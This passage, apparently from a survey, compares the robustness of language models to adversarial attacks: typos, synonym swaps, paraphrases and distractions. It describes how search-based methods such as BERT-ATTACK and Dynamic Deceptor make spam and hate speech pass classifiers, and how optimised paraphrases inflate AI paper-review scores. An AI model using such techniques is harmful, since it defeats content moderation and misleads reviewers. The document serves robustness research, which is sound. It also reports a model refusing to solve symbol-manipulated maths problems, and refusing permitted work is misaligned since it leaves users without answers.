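In *PromptRobust*, word-level attacks did the most damage and sentence-level attacks the least, the reverse of the order for GPT-4 on AdvGLUE. But the sentence-level attacks in *PromptRobust* are all distractions. Its closest equivalent to paraphrases is a set of prompts reworded to imitate speakers of other languages, which GPT-4 wrote in those languages and Google Translate turned into English. In one example, a long sentence addressing the model as a mathematics instructor became "Compute the result of", followed by the problem. If we group the rewordings with the distractions, as AdvGLUE does, their average performance drop is about 15%, half that of the word-level attacks.

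The word-level attacks also had the advantage of a search. Their programs tested replacements on the model and kept the ones that hurt its performance, which took about 100 passes through the dataset on average for each adversarial instruction. The distractions were fixed phrases and 50 random strings of ten characters, and no program refined them this way. Part of the gap between roughly 32% and 12% therefore comes from the search.

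The search for an attack can also ruin the instruction. TextFooler changed "calculate the answer to the following problem" to "calculate the address to the following problem", which a person might also get wrong. Zhu and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare 100 altered instructions with the originals, and reported that at least 85% were acceptable. The standard seems generous, since one accepted instruction read "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with". Zhu and colleagues found that leaving out the unacceptable instructions did not change their conclusions. The volunteers did not check the distractions.

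The paper gives two figures for word-level attacks, 39% in the introduction and 33% in the results. The 33% is BERT-ATTACK's average alone, and including TextFooler would lower it to 32%. No calculation in the results produces 39%. Plain averages of the 13 dataset figures are higher than the printed averages for all seven attacks, including TextFooler (34%) and BERT-ATTACK (35%), but the broad order of the families stays the same.

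These averages also conceal very large differences between models:

| Model | Average drop over all seven attacks |
|---|---|
| Vicuna | 69% |
| Llama 2 | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 18% |
| T5 | 13% |
| UL2 | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 8% |

Vicuna and Llama 2 raise the overall figures a great deal, and neither was a reliable classifier even with clean instructions. Vicuna averaged 21% accuracy on film reviews with those instructions, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to produce a usable answer. Altering the instructions for such a model may matter because it makes the answer format unclear, rather than because it disguises meaning. GPT-4's low figure, in contrast, may understate its vulnerability, because its adversarial instructions came from searches on ChatGPT.

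Including worked examples in the instruction reduced the average drop. It was 21% with three examples and 33% to 34% with none, probably because the examples still showed the model what to do when the wording did not.

### Newer attacks on classifiers

By 2025, PromptAttack's fixed requests had almost stopped working, but two methods from Sultana and colleagues, Static Deceptor and Dynamic Deceptor, often succeeded. Both revise a text in response to the target's answers, but only Dynamic Deceptor includes an analysis of each answer. The success rates below cover texts that the target classified correctly before the attack.

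| Original text | GPT-4o: Dynamic | GPT-4o: Static | Llama-3-70B: Dynamic | Llama-3-70B: Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Spam from a second collection | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False news claims | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

Against GPT-4o, the extra analysis added 7 points on average, mostly from the text messages. Feedback on success or failure seems to matter more than an explanation of the target's reasoning.

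All the original texts were spam, hateful, toxic or false, so the attacks only had to make harmful text look harmless. This makes validity a serious problem. Sultana and colleagues inspected the results and found that rewritten hate speech and toxic comments often seemed less aggressive, spam often had placeholders in place of links and phone numbers, and some false claims gained invented scenarios. If a rewrite removes the hatred from a message, a classifier that lets it through is correct, so the 97% for hate speech is best read as an upper limit on the rate of real errors.

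Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites were hard to detect. A perplexity filter, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean texts, missed at least 91% of the successful rewrites, and a language model that looked for signs of tampering missed at least 95%. Paraphrasing the text before classifying it restored the right answer in only 1% to 25% of cases, a much weaker defence than the clean-up against PromptAttack. It worked particularly badly on hate speech, because the paraphrasing model tended to soften the text further.

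*PivotAttack* (2026) is a word-level method for targets that return only a label, with no confidence score. In one comparison it misled the target on 46% to 52% of film reviews while changing about 6% of the words, but on only 13% to 19% of business and product reviews, where it changed about 2%. An older method, LimeAttack, did 1 to 3 percentage points worse on each collection. Small word changes can still mislead some models, but these results can't be compared directly with those for whole-text rewriting, because the tasks and targets differ.

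### Attacks on models that review papers

An attack on a model that reviews papers succeeds if it raises the paper's score. Kaneko searched for high-scoring paraphrases of abstracts, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4 as reviewers. The table shows the average of their scores, and the last column gives the range across five attacking models.

| Conference format | Scale | Original abstract | Optimised paraphrase |
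|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 1–5 | 2.1 | 2.8–3.8 |
| NeurIPS | 1–6 | 2.3 | 2.9–4.8 |
| ICML | 1–5 | 1.9 | 3.0–3.7 |
| ICLR | 0–10 | 4.2 | 5.2–6.4 |
| AAAI | 1–8 | 3.0 | 4.4–5.7 |

At the last four conferences, ordinary paraphrases added only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so most of the rise came from the feedback. Kaneko used papers that the conferences hadn't accepted and that the models had scored below half the maximum. Strong papers might gain less because their scores have less room to rise.

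Lin and colleagues attacked the same kind of target, but a program can't try every word in a whole paper. They therefore asked the model to review the unaltered paper and looked for passages whose wording reappeared in the review. They assumed the model had given these passages the most weight, so they changed those. They ran character-level, word-level and sentence-level attacks this way on GPT-4o and three other models.

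They count an attack as successful if the total of the model's eight scores rises by at least one point. The scores use scales such as 1 to 10, so a one-point rise on originality alone is enough. If the model's scores vary slightly between readings, the total could rise that much by chance, so Lin and colleagues also tested whether scores rose significantly across all the papers. Success here is a much smaller change than getting a classifier to accept a spam message as genuine.

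### How much does tailoring add?

Xu and colleagues' results only modestly support their objection to transferred text. Without examples, the text that GPT-3.5 wrote to fool itself succeeded on 42.5% of items. Text that the smaller Llama 2 model wrote to fool itself succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 38.2%, about 4 points less.

Text that GPT-3.5 wrote when given examples misled the smaller Llama 2 model on 64.9% of items and the larger one on 73.8%, compared with 50.8% and 63.2% at best when those models attacked themselves. The writer's capability evidently mattered more than whether the writer and target were the same model. PromptAttack also makes little use of the target's weaknesses, since the writing model has to guess what will fool the target instead of learning from failed attempts.

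Tailoring matters more when a search does use the target's responses. In *PromptRobust*, BERT-ATTACK instructions made on ChatGPT lowered T5's performance by only 5% and UL2's by 8%. Instructions made on T5 did more harm to ChatGPT, at 18%, but their average effect on Vicuna was to raise its score to 2.4 times the original. (Vicuna's clean scores were so low that almost any change of wording could help.)

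In the test with paper reviewers, Kaneko measured how much of the gain remained when a different model scored the optimised abstract. The original abstracts had an average score of 2.7.

| Reviewer used in the search | Score from the same reviewer | Score from other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Sonnet 4 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

About a third to three fifths of the gain carried over to other models. An author who doesn't know which model will review the paper can still raise the paper's score, but by less.

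Sultana and colleagues report much higher transfer. Between 68% and 100% of Dynamic Deceptor's successful texts also misled other classifiers, depending on the dataset and the model that wrote them. These rates exclude failed attempts, so they aren't overall success rates. Some of the texts may also no longer contain anything hateful, in which case the other classifiers were right to accept them.

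## Which changes hurt the models of 2025 and 2026 most?

In *Brittlebench*, published in October 2026, damaged words lowered recent models' scores by 6 to 9 points, while paraphrases lowered most of them by about a point or less. Stray quotation marks around the question hurt some open models even more than damaged words did. Romanou and colleagues did not search for the most harmful changes, so an attacker who can query the model might do more damage.

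The tests covered GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The questions came from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU and GPQA (exam questions), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. Each model answered the clean questions and then 15 altered versions of them, each made with a different change.

| Group | Changes |
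|---|---|
| Word-level | typos; deleting common words; joining words; splitting words; spaces around punctuation; random runs of spaces |
| Padding | five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end |
| Augmentation | a persona; an emotional phrase; an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | new words; new syntax; free rewording |

*Brittlebench* counts synonym swaps as paraphrases, so its word-level group contains none. Its padding and augmentation are closest to the distractions in AdvGLUE, and it has no human-crafted examples.

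The default settings are severe. Each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo. Each character has a 10% chance of being followed by a run of up to ten spaces, which splits many longer words.

### Did the questions keep their meaning?

Romanou and colleagues accept a change if the right answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions by this standard, 100 for each pairing of a benchmark with one of the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted words, joined words and split words. It rejected five, so 99.8% kept the crucial information. The failures involved words essential to a question's logic, such as a split "greater than" or a missing "of" between two quantities.

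Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. The experts probably accepted fewer than 99.8% of the questions. If GPT-5 rejected almost nothing in that sample either, nearly all the disagreements were questions that only the experts rejected, or about 6% of the sample. If a model with 79% clean accuracy had to guess among four options on those questions, its overall accuracy would fall by about 3 points because the questions were flawed.

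The 99.8% figure doesn't cover the runs of spaces or the paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and about 98% of the experts' quality ratings for them were 4 or 5 out of 5.

### The worst change in each group

The table gives the loss in percentage points under the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
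|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

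Word-level changes lowered all eight models' scores by similar amounts, although the largest open models have about 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. Paraphrasing lowered scores by at most 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5, and both Llama 3.1 models scored 2 to 3 points higher on paraphrased questions.

Taking the worst change favours the word-level group, which has six chances to contain a very damaging one while the other groups have three. The separate results for four of the models show how much this matters:

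| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Common words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Random runs of spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Words joined | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Words split | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Paraphrase: new words | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
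| Paraphrase: new syntax | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Paraphrase: free rewording | −0.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Claude loses an average of 3.2 points over the six word-level changes and 0.1 over the three paraphrases, so word-level changes still hurt it more. GPT-5's average losses are nearly the same, at 5.5 and 5.0. Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much the worst-case losses depend on the choice of benchmarks. GPT-5's loss could be from 4 to 17 points for word-level changes and from 1 to 12 for paraphrases, while Claude's ranges (4 to 10 and 0 to 1.5) don't overlap.

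GPT-5's losses on paraphrases may have little to do with paraphrasing. It lost at least 3.5 points under every change except padding. One of those changes, adding spaces around punctuation, lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. GPT-5 was also run in an unusual setting, with minimal reasoning, and scored lower on the clean questions than Qwen 3 32B, so these results don't show how it performs when it can reason at length.

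Claude's worst result came from the random runs of spaces, which few people would ever type. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy but hardly made it sturdier. The average loss from typos, deleted words and runs of spaces fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. (In the main results the same three changes cost Claude 5.1 points on average, so the two tests must differ in some other way too.)

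GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases without feedback from the models under test. Dynamic Deceptor uses such feedback, so its high success rates don't contradict the small losses from the paraphrases.

### Quotation marks and broken code

Adding five quotation marks at each end of the question caused the largest losses. Qwen 3 8B's score fell from 78.5% to 62.0%, and from 76.7% to 49.4% when the prompt included worked examples. *Brittlebench* reports a largest average loss of 21%, which matches the effect of quotation marks on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama in the study.

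That model's accuracy fell to 21.9%, and to 10.7% with worked examples. Guessing would score higher, so the model must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read, as Vicuna did in *PromptRobust*.

Romanou and colleagues found a similar effect in programming. Word-level changes lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the errors into their programs, such as writing "numbe r" for "number", so the code would not run even where the logic was right.

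Results on school mathematics were less consistent. Word-level changes lowered Qwen 3 32B's score by 15 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 3. Padding lowered Qwen's score by 45 points, while augmentation raised Llama's by 12.

### Typos in GPT-5.4

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested a newer model with a lower rate of typos. Their program altered one word in ten by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("reaspn") or swapping two adjacent letters ("porblem"). The four tasks were answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, reasoning about everyday physical situations, choosing the best continuation of a text, and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

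| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

GPT-5.4 lost 9 points to keyboard errors with reasoning off and 15 with high reasoning. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, because early misreadings spread through a longer chain of steps. The evidence for that is thin, since they gave the GPT models only 100 questions per task and the pattern isn't consistent. With reasoning, the loss from keyboard errors rose from 6 points to 23 on choosing a continuation but fell from 16 to 8 on physical reasoning. The results do show that reasoning didn't reliably protect the models.

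Some of the errors on GSM8K may be correct answers to altered problems. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the failures there involve numbers. If a swap turns 15 into 51, the right answer changes, but a model that finds the new answer is still marked wrong. *Brittlebench* avoids this by leaving equations and mathematical expressions unchanged.

The size of the effect is also uncertain for the smaller models. In the main experiment, swapped letters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a later experiment with the same model, task and share of damaged words, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%.

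Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", a mild form of distraction. The fillers had almost no effect on the four small open models in their main experiment. On GSM8K, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 84.5% on clean text, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with swapped letters. They didn't test fillers on GPT-5.4.

Typos have a similar effect in specialised text. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) added one typo every two, three or four words to legal questions, and all three models tested did worse, by different amounts. GPT-4.1 nano began several answers with "Likely a typo", even though the prompt asked for only the letter of the right option.

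### Word replacement and rearranged text

Recent tests of the classic word-level attack, which replaces words with others that fit the context, are harder to find than tests of typos. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) includes one, using BERT to substitute words in law exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash still performed relatively well, particularly on multiple choice. The test made a single pass of substitutions without searching for the ones that would mislead the model, so it was much weaker than BERT-ATTACK.

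*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) goes beyond typos and transforms the text of mathematics problems in 13 ways, some of which manipulate individual characters or symbols. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%. Claude's loss was mostly due to its refusal to work on prompts with manipulated symbols. The benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, although the text hadn't misled Claude about the mathematics. Causing refusals might still be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a model from answering.

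GPT-5.4's loss of 3% is smaller than its losses of 5 to 15 points in the typo experiment, possibly because a model can undo a systematic transformation, which keeps every character, while a random typo destroys information. The two tests also use different questions, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

### When irrelevant text changes the answer

An average can hide a good deal of movement, because some questions get harder after a change while others get easier. *Brittlebench* measures this by splitting the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of its wording:

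$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The first term is large when some questions are hard in every version and others are easy in every version. The second is large when a model answers some wordings of a question correctly and others incorrectly. For example, a question that a model answers correctly in 12 of 16 versions has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, while a question it always answers correctly has a variance of zero.

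Romanou and colleagues define the brittleness score as the second term's share of the total. The score was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude. They ran each version only once, so the score also includes any answers that would have changed on a second run of the same text.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, dealt with that problem by asking each question 20 times alone and 20 times after about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text, made up of invented words of random letters. They then subtracted the change that chance alone would produce. The results below are in percentage points and are for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

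| Model | Change in overall accuracy | Average change per question, up or down | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by less than a point on each of the study's four benchmarks, but nonsense text made it less likely to answer some questions correctly and more likely to answer others correctly. An attack success rate based only on questions the model first answered correctly would count the losses but not the gains, so it could make the text look damaging even though overall accuracy barely changed.

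Nonsense text affected different questions in different models, with no correlation between models on average. Knowing which questions it affected in GPT-5.4 would not help someone choose questions to use against GPT-5.5. Longer irrelevant text tended to cause more instability, and more reasoning reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. All the models in the table had reasoning off except Gemini, which used its lowest setting.

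### Irrelevant facts in mathematics problems

An irrelevant sentence with extra numbers in a mathematics problem looks as though it might matter, and it seems to do much more damage than nonsense words, which are easy to recognise as irrelevant. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added such sentences to school problems in Bangla. Adding two lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%, and the models' written solutions show that they used the irrelevant details in their calculations. These models are older than GPT-5.5, and Bangla may be harder for them than English, so the comparison with nonsense words is weak evidence at most.

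Such sentences need checking to make sure they are really irrelevant, since an extra quantity can easily change the answer. *DAGGER* (2026), which also uses Bangla problems, has a language model write only the extra sentences and choose where to insert them, which leaves the original wording intact. The sentences give quantities for related people, places or situations. After a two-stage check, 3,685 altered versions of 1,250 problems remained.

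*Lost in the Noise* (2026) examines attention in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, as it solves problems of this kind. Attention determines how much each earlier word influences the model's next step. One problem begins with "You have a cat and a dog" and adds a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. Attention to the irrelevant words was much higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, but this doesn't establish that the attention caused the errors.

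Reasoning doesn't reliably help agents either. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) added noise to users' requests and to the output of an agent's tools, and found that reasoning ability and robustness were not closely related. The reasoning models often failed to filter out the noise and sometimes invented facts to explain it.

### AdvGLUE on newer models

*aiXamine* reports recent scores on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ for many models. The commercial models, most of them small or fast versions, were tested in late 2025. The table shows average accuracy over the five tasks, and its last column shows accuracy on AdvGLUE++'s two-label NLI task alone.

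| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | AdvGLUE++, two-label NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 85.4% | 68.9% | 52.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.2% | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2% | 64.0% | 52.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.0% | 58.5% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8% | 57.6% | 43.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.2% | 53.2% | 41.9% |

The AdvGLUE scores can't rank the three families, because *aiXamine* reports them only by task and uses the public set of 576 items, which mixes all three. It also reports no clean scores, so nobody can tell how many errors the adversarial changes caused.

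The lower scores on AdvGLUE++, which contains only word-level attacks, are doubtful evidence that such attacks are still very effective. On NLI, all six models scored between 81% and 96% in AdvGLUE but only about 50% in AdvGLUE++. Wrong labels are the most likely explanation, as with the duplicate questions in AdvGLUE++. *aiXamine* describes the changes in both test sets as "altering semantic intent". If so, the original labels may no longer apply.

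The most striking figure in *aiXamine* needs similar caution. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.9% over the two test sets, but a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 2.6%. *aiXamine* attributes the fall to overconfidence caused by this training. But guessing would get a third to a half of these items right, so a score of 2.6% probably means that the model seldom gave a usable answer, perhaps because *aiXamine* stopped every response after 2,048 tokens and such models often reason for longer.

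### Human-written tests

ANLI remains in use as a test set, but scores on it for the leading chat models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (September 2026) uses it to evaluate models that read a graph of simple facts instead of the text. Switching from text to graphs lowered scores by 9 to 14 points on ANLI and by 1.9 on SNLI, an older NLI set whose writers weren't trying to fool a model. The conversion evidently loses much of the subtle wording that makes ANLI hard, but this is weak evidence of how often ANLI would mislead a current chat model.

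Experts wrote another set of questions, Humanity's Last Exam, to be too hard for the models of its time. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang tested models on a sample of it with reasoning off. GPT-5.5 answered 12.9% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.4 11.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 7.8%. These scores understate what the models can do with reasoning on. The questions demand specialist knowledge that most human readers lack, so they aren't really adversarial examples.

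*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four models on misleading questions about recent events in the United States and Canada. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote the questions to imitate people who misremember names, confuse events or slip in false claims. Each question had six possible answers, so guessing would score about 17%. Grok 4 answered 70% correctly and GPT-5 only 19%, although the best and worst of the four models had been just 8 points apart on the ordinary questions. GPT-5 scored between 12% and 28% on each of the four days of the test. Unlike a typo or a paraphrase, a false detail changes what the question says, so these scores measure whether a model corrects a mistaken user more than whether it can handle a harmless change in wording.

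## Why do studies rank the families differently?

Five sets of results compare the families on the same models, and no two rank them in the same order. The sets of results also differ in almost every other respect.

| Test | Target models | Text changed | Search | Measure | Order, most damaging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, AdvGLUE (2021) | ten fine-tuned models | test items | on surrogates for word changes and most rewrites; none for distractions | robust accuracy | human-crafted, sentence, word |
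| AdvGLUE on chat models (2023) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | the same items | as above | success, all errors | GPT-3.5: sentence and human-crafted level, then word. GPT-4: sentence, then word and human-crafted level |
| Xu and colleagues (2023) | GPT-3.5 | test items | none: one request per change | success, items first answered correctly | sentence, character, word |
| Zhu and colleagues (2023) | six models, including ChatGPT | instructions | on the target for words and typos; none for distractions | performance drop rate | word, then typos and rewordings, then distractions |
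| Romanou and colleagues (2026) | eight models, including GPT-5 | exam questions | none | points lost under the worst change | damaged words and padding, then paraphrases |

### Search

Near-synonyms change rank the most in this table. They did about the most damage in the test by Zhu and colleagues, which involved a search, and the least in the test by Xu and colleagues, which did not.

The other tests mostly follow the same pattern. Without a search, typos did more damage than near-synonyms, in PromptAttack and *Brittlebench* alike. With one, near-synonyms did more damage than typos, both in instructions and in the AdvGLUE items that researchers gave to GPT-4. (BERT is an exception, since AdvGLUE's typos hurt it more than its synonyms did.)

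Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, isolated the effect of searching for damaging replacements. They chose random positions in each of 300 passages and replaced the tokens there in two ways. One version drew the new tokens at random. The other used HotFlip, which calculates which 50 replacements are likely to do the most damage, tries each, and keeps the most damaging one.

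The measure of damage was negative log-likelihood, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, scored 3.92 on the clean passages. With up to 30% of the tokens replaced, it scored 8.52 when the replacements were random and 11.03 when they were chosen by search. Searched replacements did more damage than random ones in all six models, at both replacement rates tested. The score also depended on the number of candidates, rising from 8.91 with a shortlist of one to 11.65 with a shortlist of 100.

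This shows that a search makes the same kind of edit more harmful. It is less clear that searching alone moves near-synonyms from last place to first. A search may also favour replacements that change the right answer, and these count as successes unless people remove them. HotFlip's replacements didn't have to keep the original meaning.

### Transfer

Adversarial text that a program fits to one model can be less effective on another. In *PromptRobust*, attacks lowered the performance of ChatGPT, T5 and UL2 by 13% on average when they were developed on the same model, but by only 3% when they were developed on a different one.

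But it didn't change which family came first. Although their lead shrank after transfer, word-level attacks still lowered performance by 7% on average, while typos, rewordings and distractions each lowered it by 1% to 2%.

Transfer might still explain why sentence-level text misled GPT-4 most often on AdvGLUE. The word changes came from searches on BERT and RoBERTa, so they may work less well on GPT-4, while a phrase like "and true is true" isn't fitted to any particular model. Word-level text built on newer chat models did mislead GPT-4 more often than AdvGLUE's sentence-level items, which fits this explanation, but nobody had checked that text's labels, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

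### Size of the change

The same percentage can affect different numbers of words, depending on whether it applies to letters or whole words. If every letter has a 5% chance of a typo, about 23% of five-letter words will contain at least one, whereas a program that replaces 5% of words changes only that 5%.

Chan and colleagues changed GPT-2's input at several rates, each time counting the unit that the change affects. Their results for three of the six changes were:

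| Change | Unit counted | Log-likelihood score at 5% | Score at 30% | Output changed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | letters | 5.91 | 7.19 | 80% |
| Random tokens | tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 58% |
| WordNet synonyms | words | 4.21 | 5.43 | 42% |

By the log-likelihood score, typos did more damage than random tokens at 5% and less at 30%. The last column shows the number of single-character edits needed to turn GPT-2's original continuation into the new one, divided by the length of the longer text. By that measure, typos did more damage at 30% as well. So the size of the change and the choice of measure can each reverse the ranking, even with the same model and passages.

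AdvGLUE and PromptAttack capped the share of words changed in word-level text but not in paraphrases. This difference probably helped the sentence-level family, but it is unclear how much equal limits would change either ranking.

### The number of tries

In their main results, Romanou and colleagues report only the worst change in each group. This biases the comparison towards finding word-level changes more harmful, because there are six of them and only three paraphrases. To correct for this, the third column averages the worst results from all 20 possible sets of three word-level changes, in percentage points lost.

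| Model | Worst of six word-level changes | Average worst of three | Worst of three paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.8 | 0.9 |

The extra tries added about 1 to 2 points to the word-level losses. They exaggerated the gap between the groups but didn't create it.

### What goes into an average

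Family averages combine attacks with little in common, so the ranking can depend on which attacks are included. Leaving out AdvSQuAD, for example, puts human-crafted text clearly first for GPT-3.5. The "sentence-level" results for AdvGLUE and *PromptRobust* also cover partly different attacks, because only AdvGLUE's include rewrites.

Averaging over models can also produce a misleading ranking. Zhu and colleagues found that distractions greatly harmed the performance of Vicuna and Llama 2 but had little effect on T5 and ChatGPT. A study with more models from the Llama family would therefore rank distractions as more harmful.

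### Harder questions or more misleading ones?

Human-crafted items may be difficult for reasons unrelated to their wording. Wang and colleagues point to numbers, negation and coreference (working out who or what a word refers to). One AdvGLUE item pairs a question about Tony's profession with a sentence saying that Tony and Marilyn were both executives but that Marilyn is now an assistant. A model has to work out that only Marilyn changed jobs to see that the sentence contains the answer.

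If such reasoning is the main obstacle, human-written items should become less effective as models improve. Typos and stray usernames are different because they add a disturbance without changing the difficulty of the original task.

The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 fits this explanation fairly well. Errors fell by 41% on clean text and by 40% on both ANLI and the number problems, so GPT-4 improved on these two almost exactly as much as on ordinary items. Errors on the CheckList templates fell by 71%. Most word-level and sentence-level attacks became only 18% to 34% less successful. The exceptions were typos, which became 52% less successful, and SCPN, whose published success rate is doubtful and didn't change.

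The older models don't show the same pattern. Between BERT and DeBERTa, errors fell by 33% on human-crafted items and by 46% on word-level ones, although better reasoning should have produced the larger fall on human-crafted items. Part of the word-level fall may be because the searches for word-level items ran on BERT, which probably made BERT's error rate unusually high.

GPT-4 may also have improved on ANLI because some of the original items were in its training data, as they had been public for years by 2023. The items do require extra reasoning, but the idea that this caused the change in ranking is still conjecture.

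### What a typo does to the tokens

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list, and the language model looks up a vector for each token. A common word such as "foolish" may be a single token that appeared many thousands of times in training. "Fo01ish" is unlikely to be on the list, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces, perhaps "fo", "01" and "ish", though the exact pieces vary by tokenizer. The vectors for these pieces carry little of the meaning of "foolish", so the model has to infer the word from the pieces and the context.

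Most synonyms and fluent paraphrases consist of familiar tokens. A distraction adds new tokens but leaves nearly all the original ones in place. This could explain why typos do more damage than near-synonyms when nobody searches for the most damaging examples. Romanou and colleagues similarly note that two versions of a question can be equivalent to a person yet reach the model as completely different tokens.

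These results suggest that unfamiliar tokens are only part of the problem. Splitting a word with a space changes its tokens but keeps all its letters. Splits lowered Qwen 3 32B's score by 0.5 points, while typos lowered it by 7.5. The typo setting affected more words (50%, compared with 30% for splits), but that difference is far too small to explain a fifteenfold gap. The typo setting also gave each letter in a chosen word a 50% chance of an error, so lost letters probably caused most of the drop. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score only about twice as much as splits did, so the tokens themselves may matter more for that model.

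### Following a change through the layers

A language model processes its tokens in a sequence of layers, each of which updates the vectors it receives from the one before. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, followed six surface changes through five open models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. The changes included typos, scanning errors and homophones (words that sound alike). At each layer $L$, they averaged the vectors for the clean text and for the changed text and measured how far the two averages diverged:

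$$D(L) = 1 - \cos\big(\bar{h}^{(L)}_{\text{clean}},\ \bar{h}^{(L)}_{\text{changed}}\big)$$

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2, the divergence was large in the early layers, and later layers removed 21% to 60% of it. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, the divergence started small and grew. These three models did, however, remove over a third of the divergence that homophones caused.

This growth was greater in larger models of the same family. In Qwen 2.5, the average divergence in the last third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the first third for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 4.1 times for the 14-billion-parameter model.

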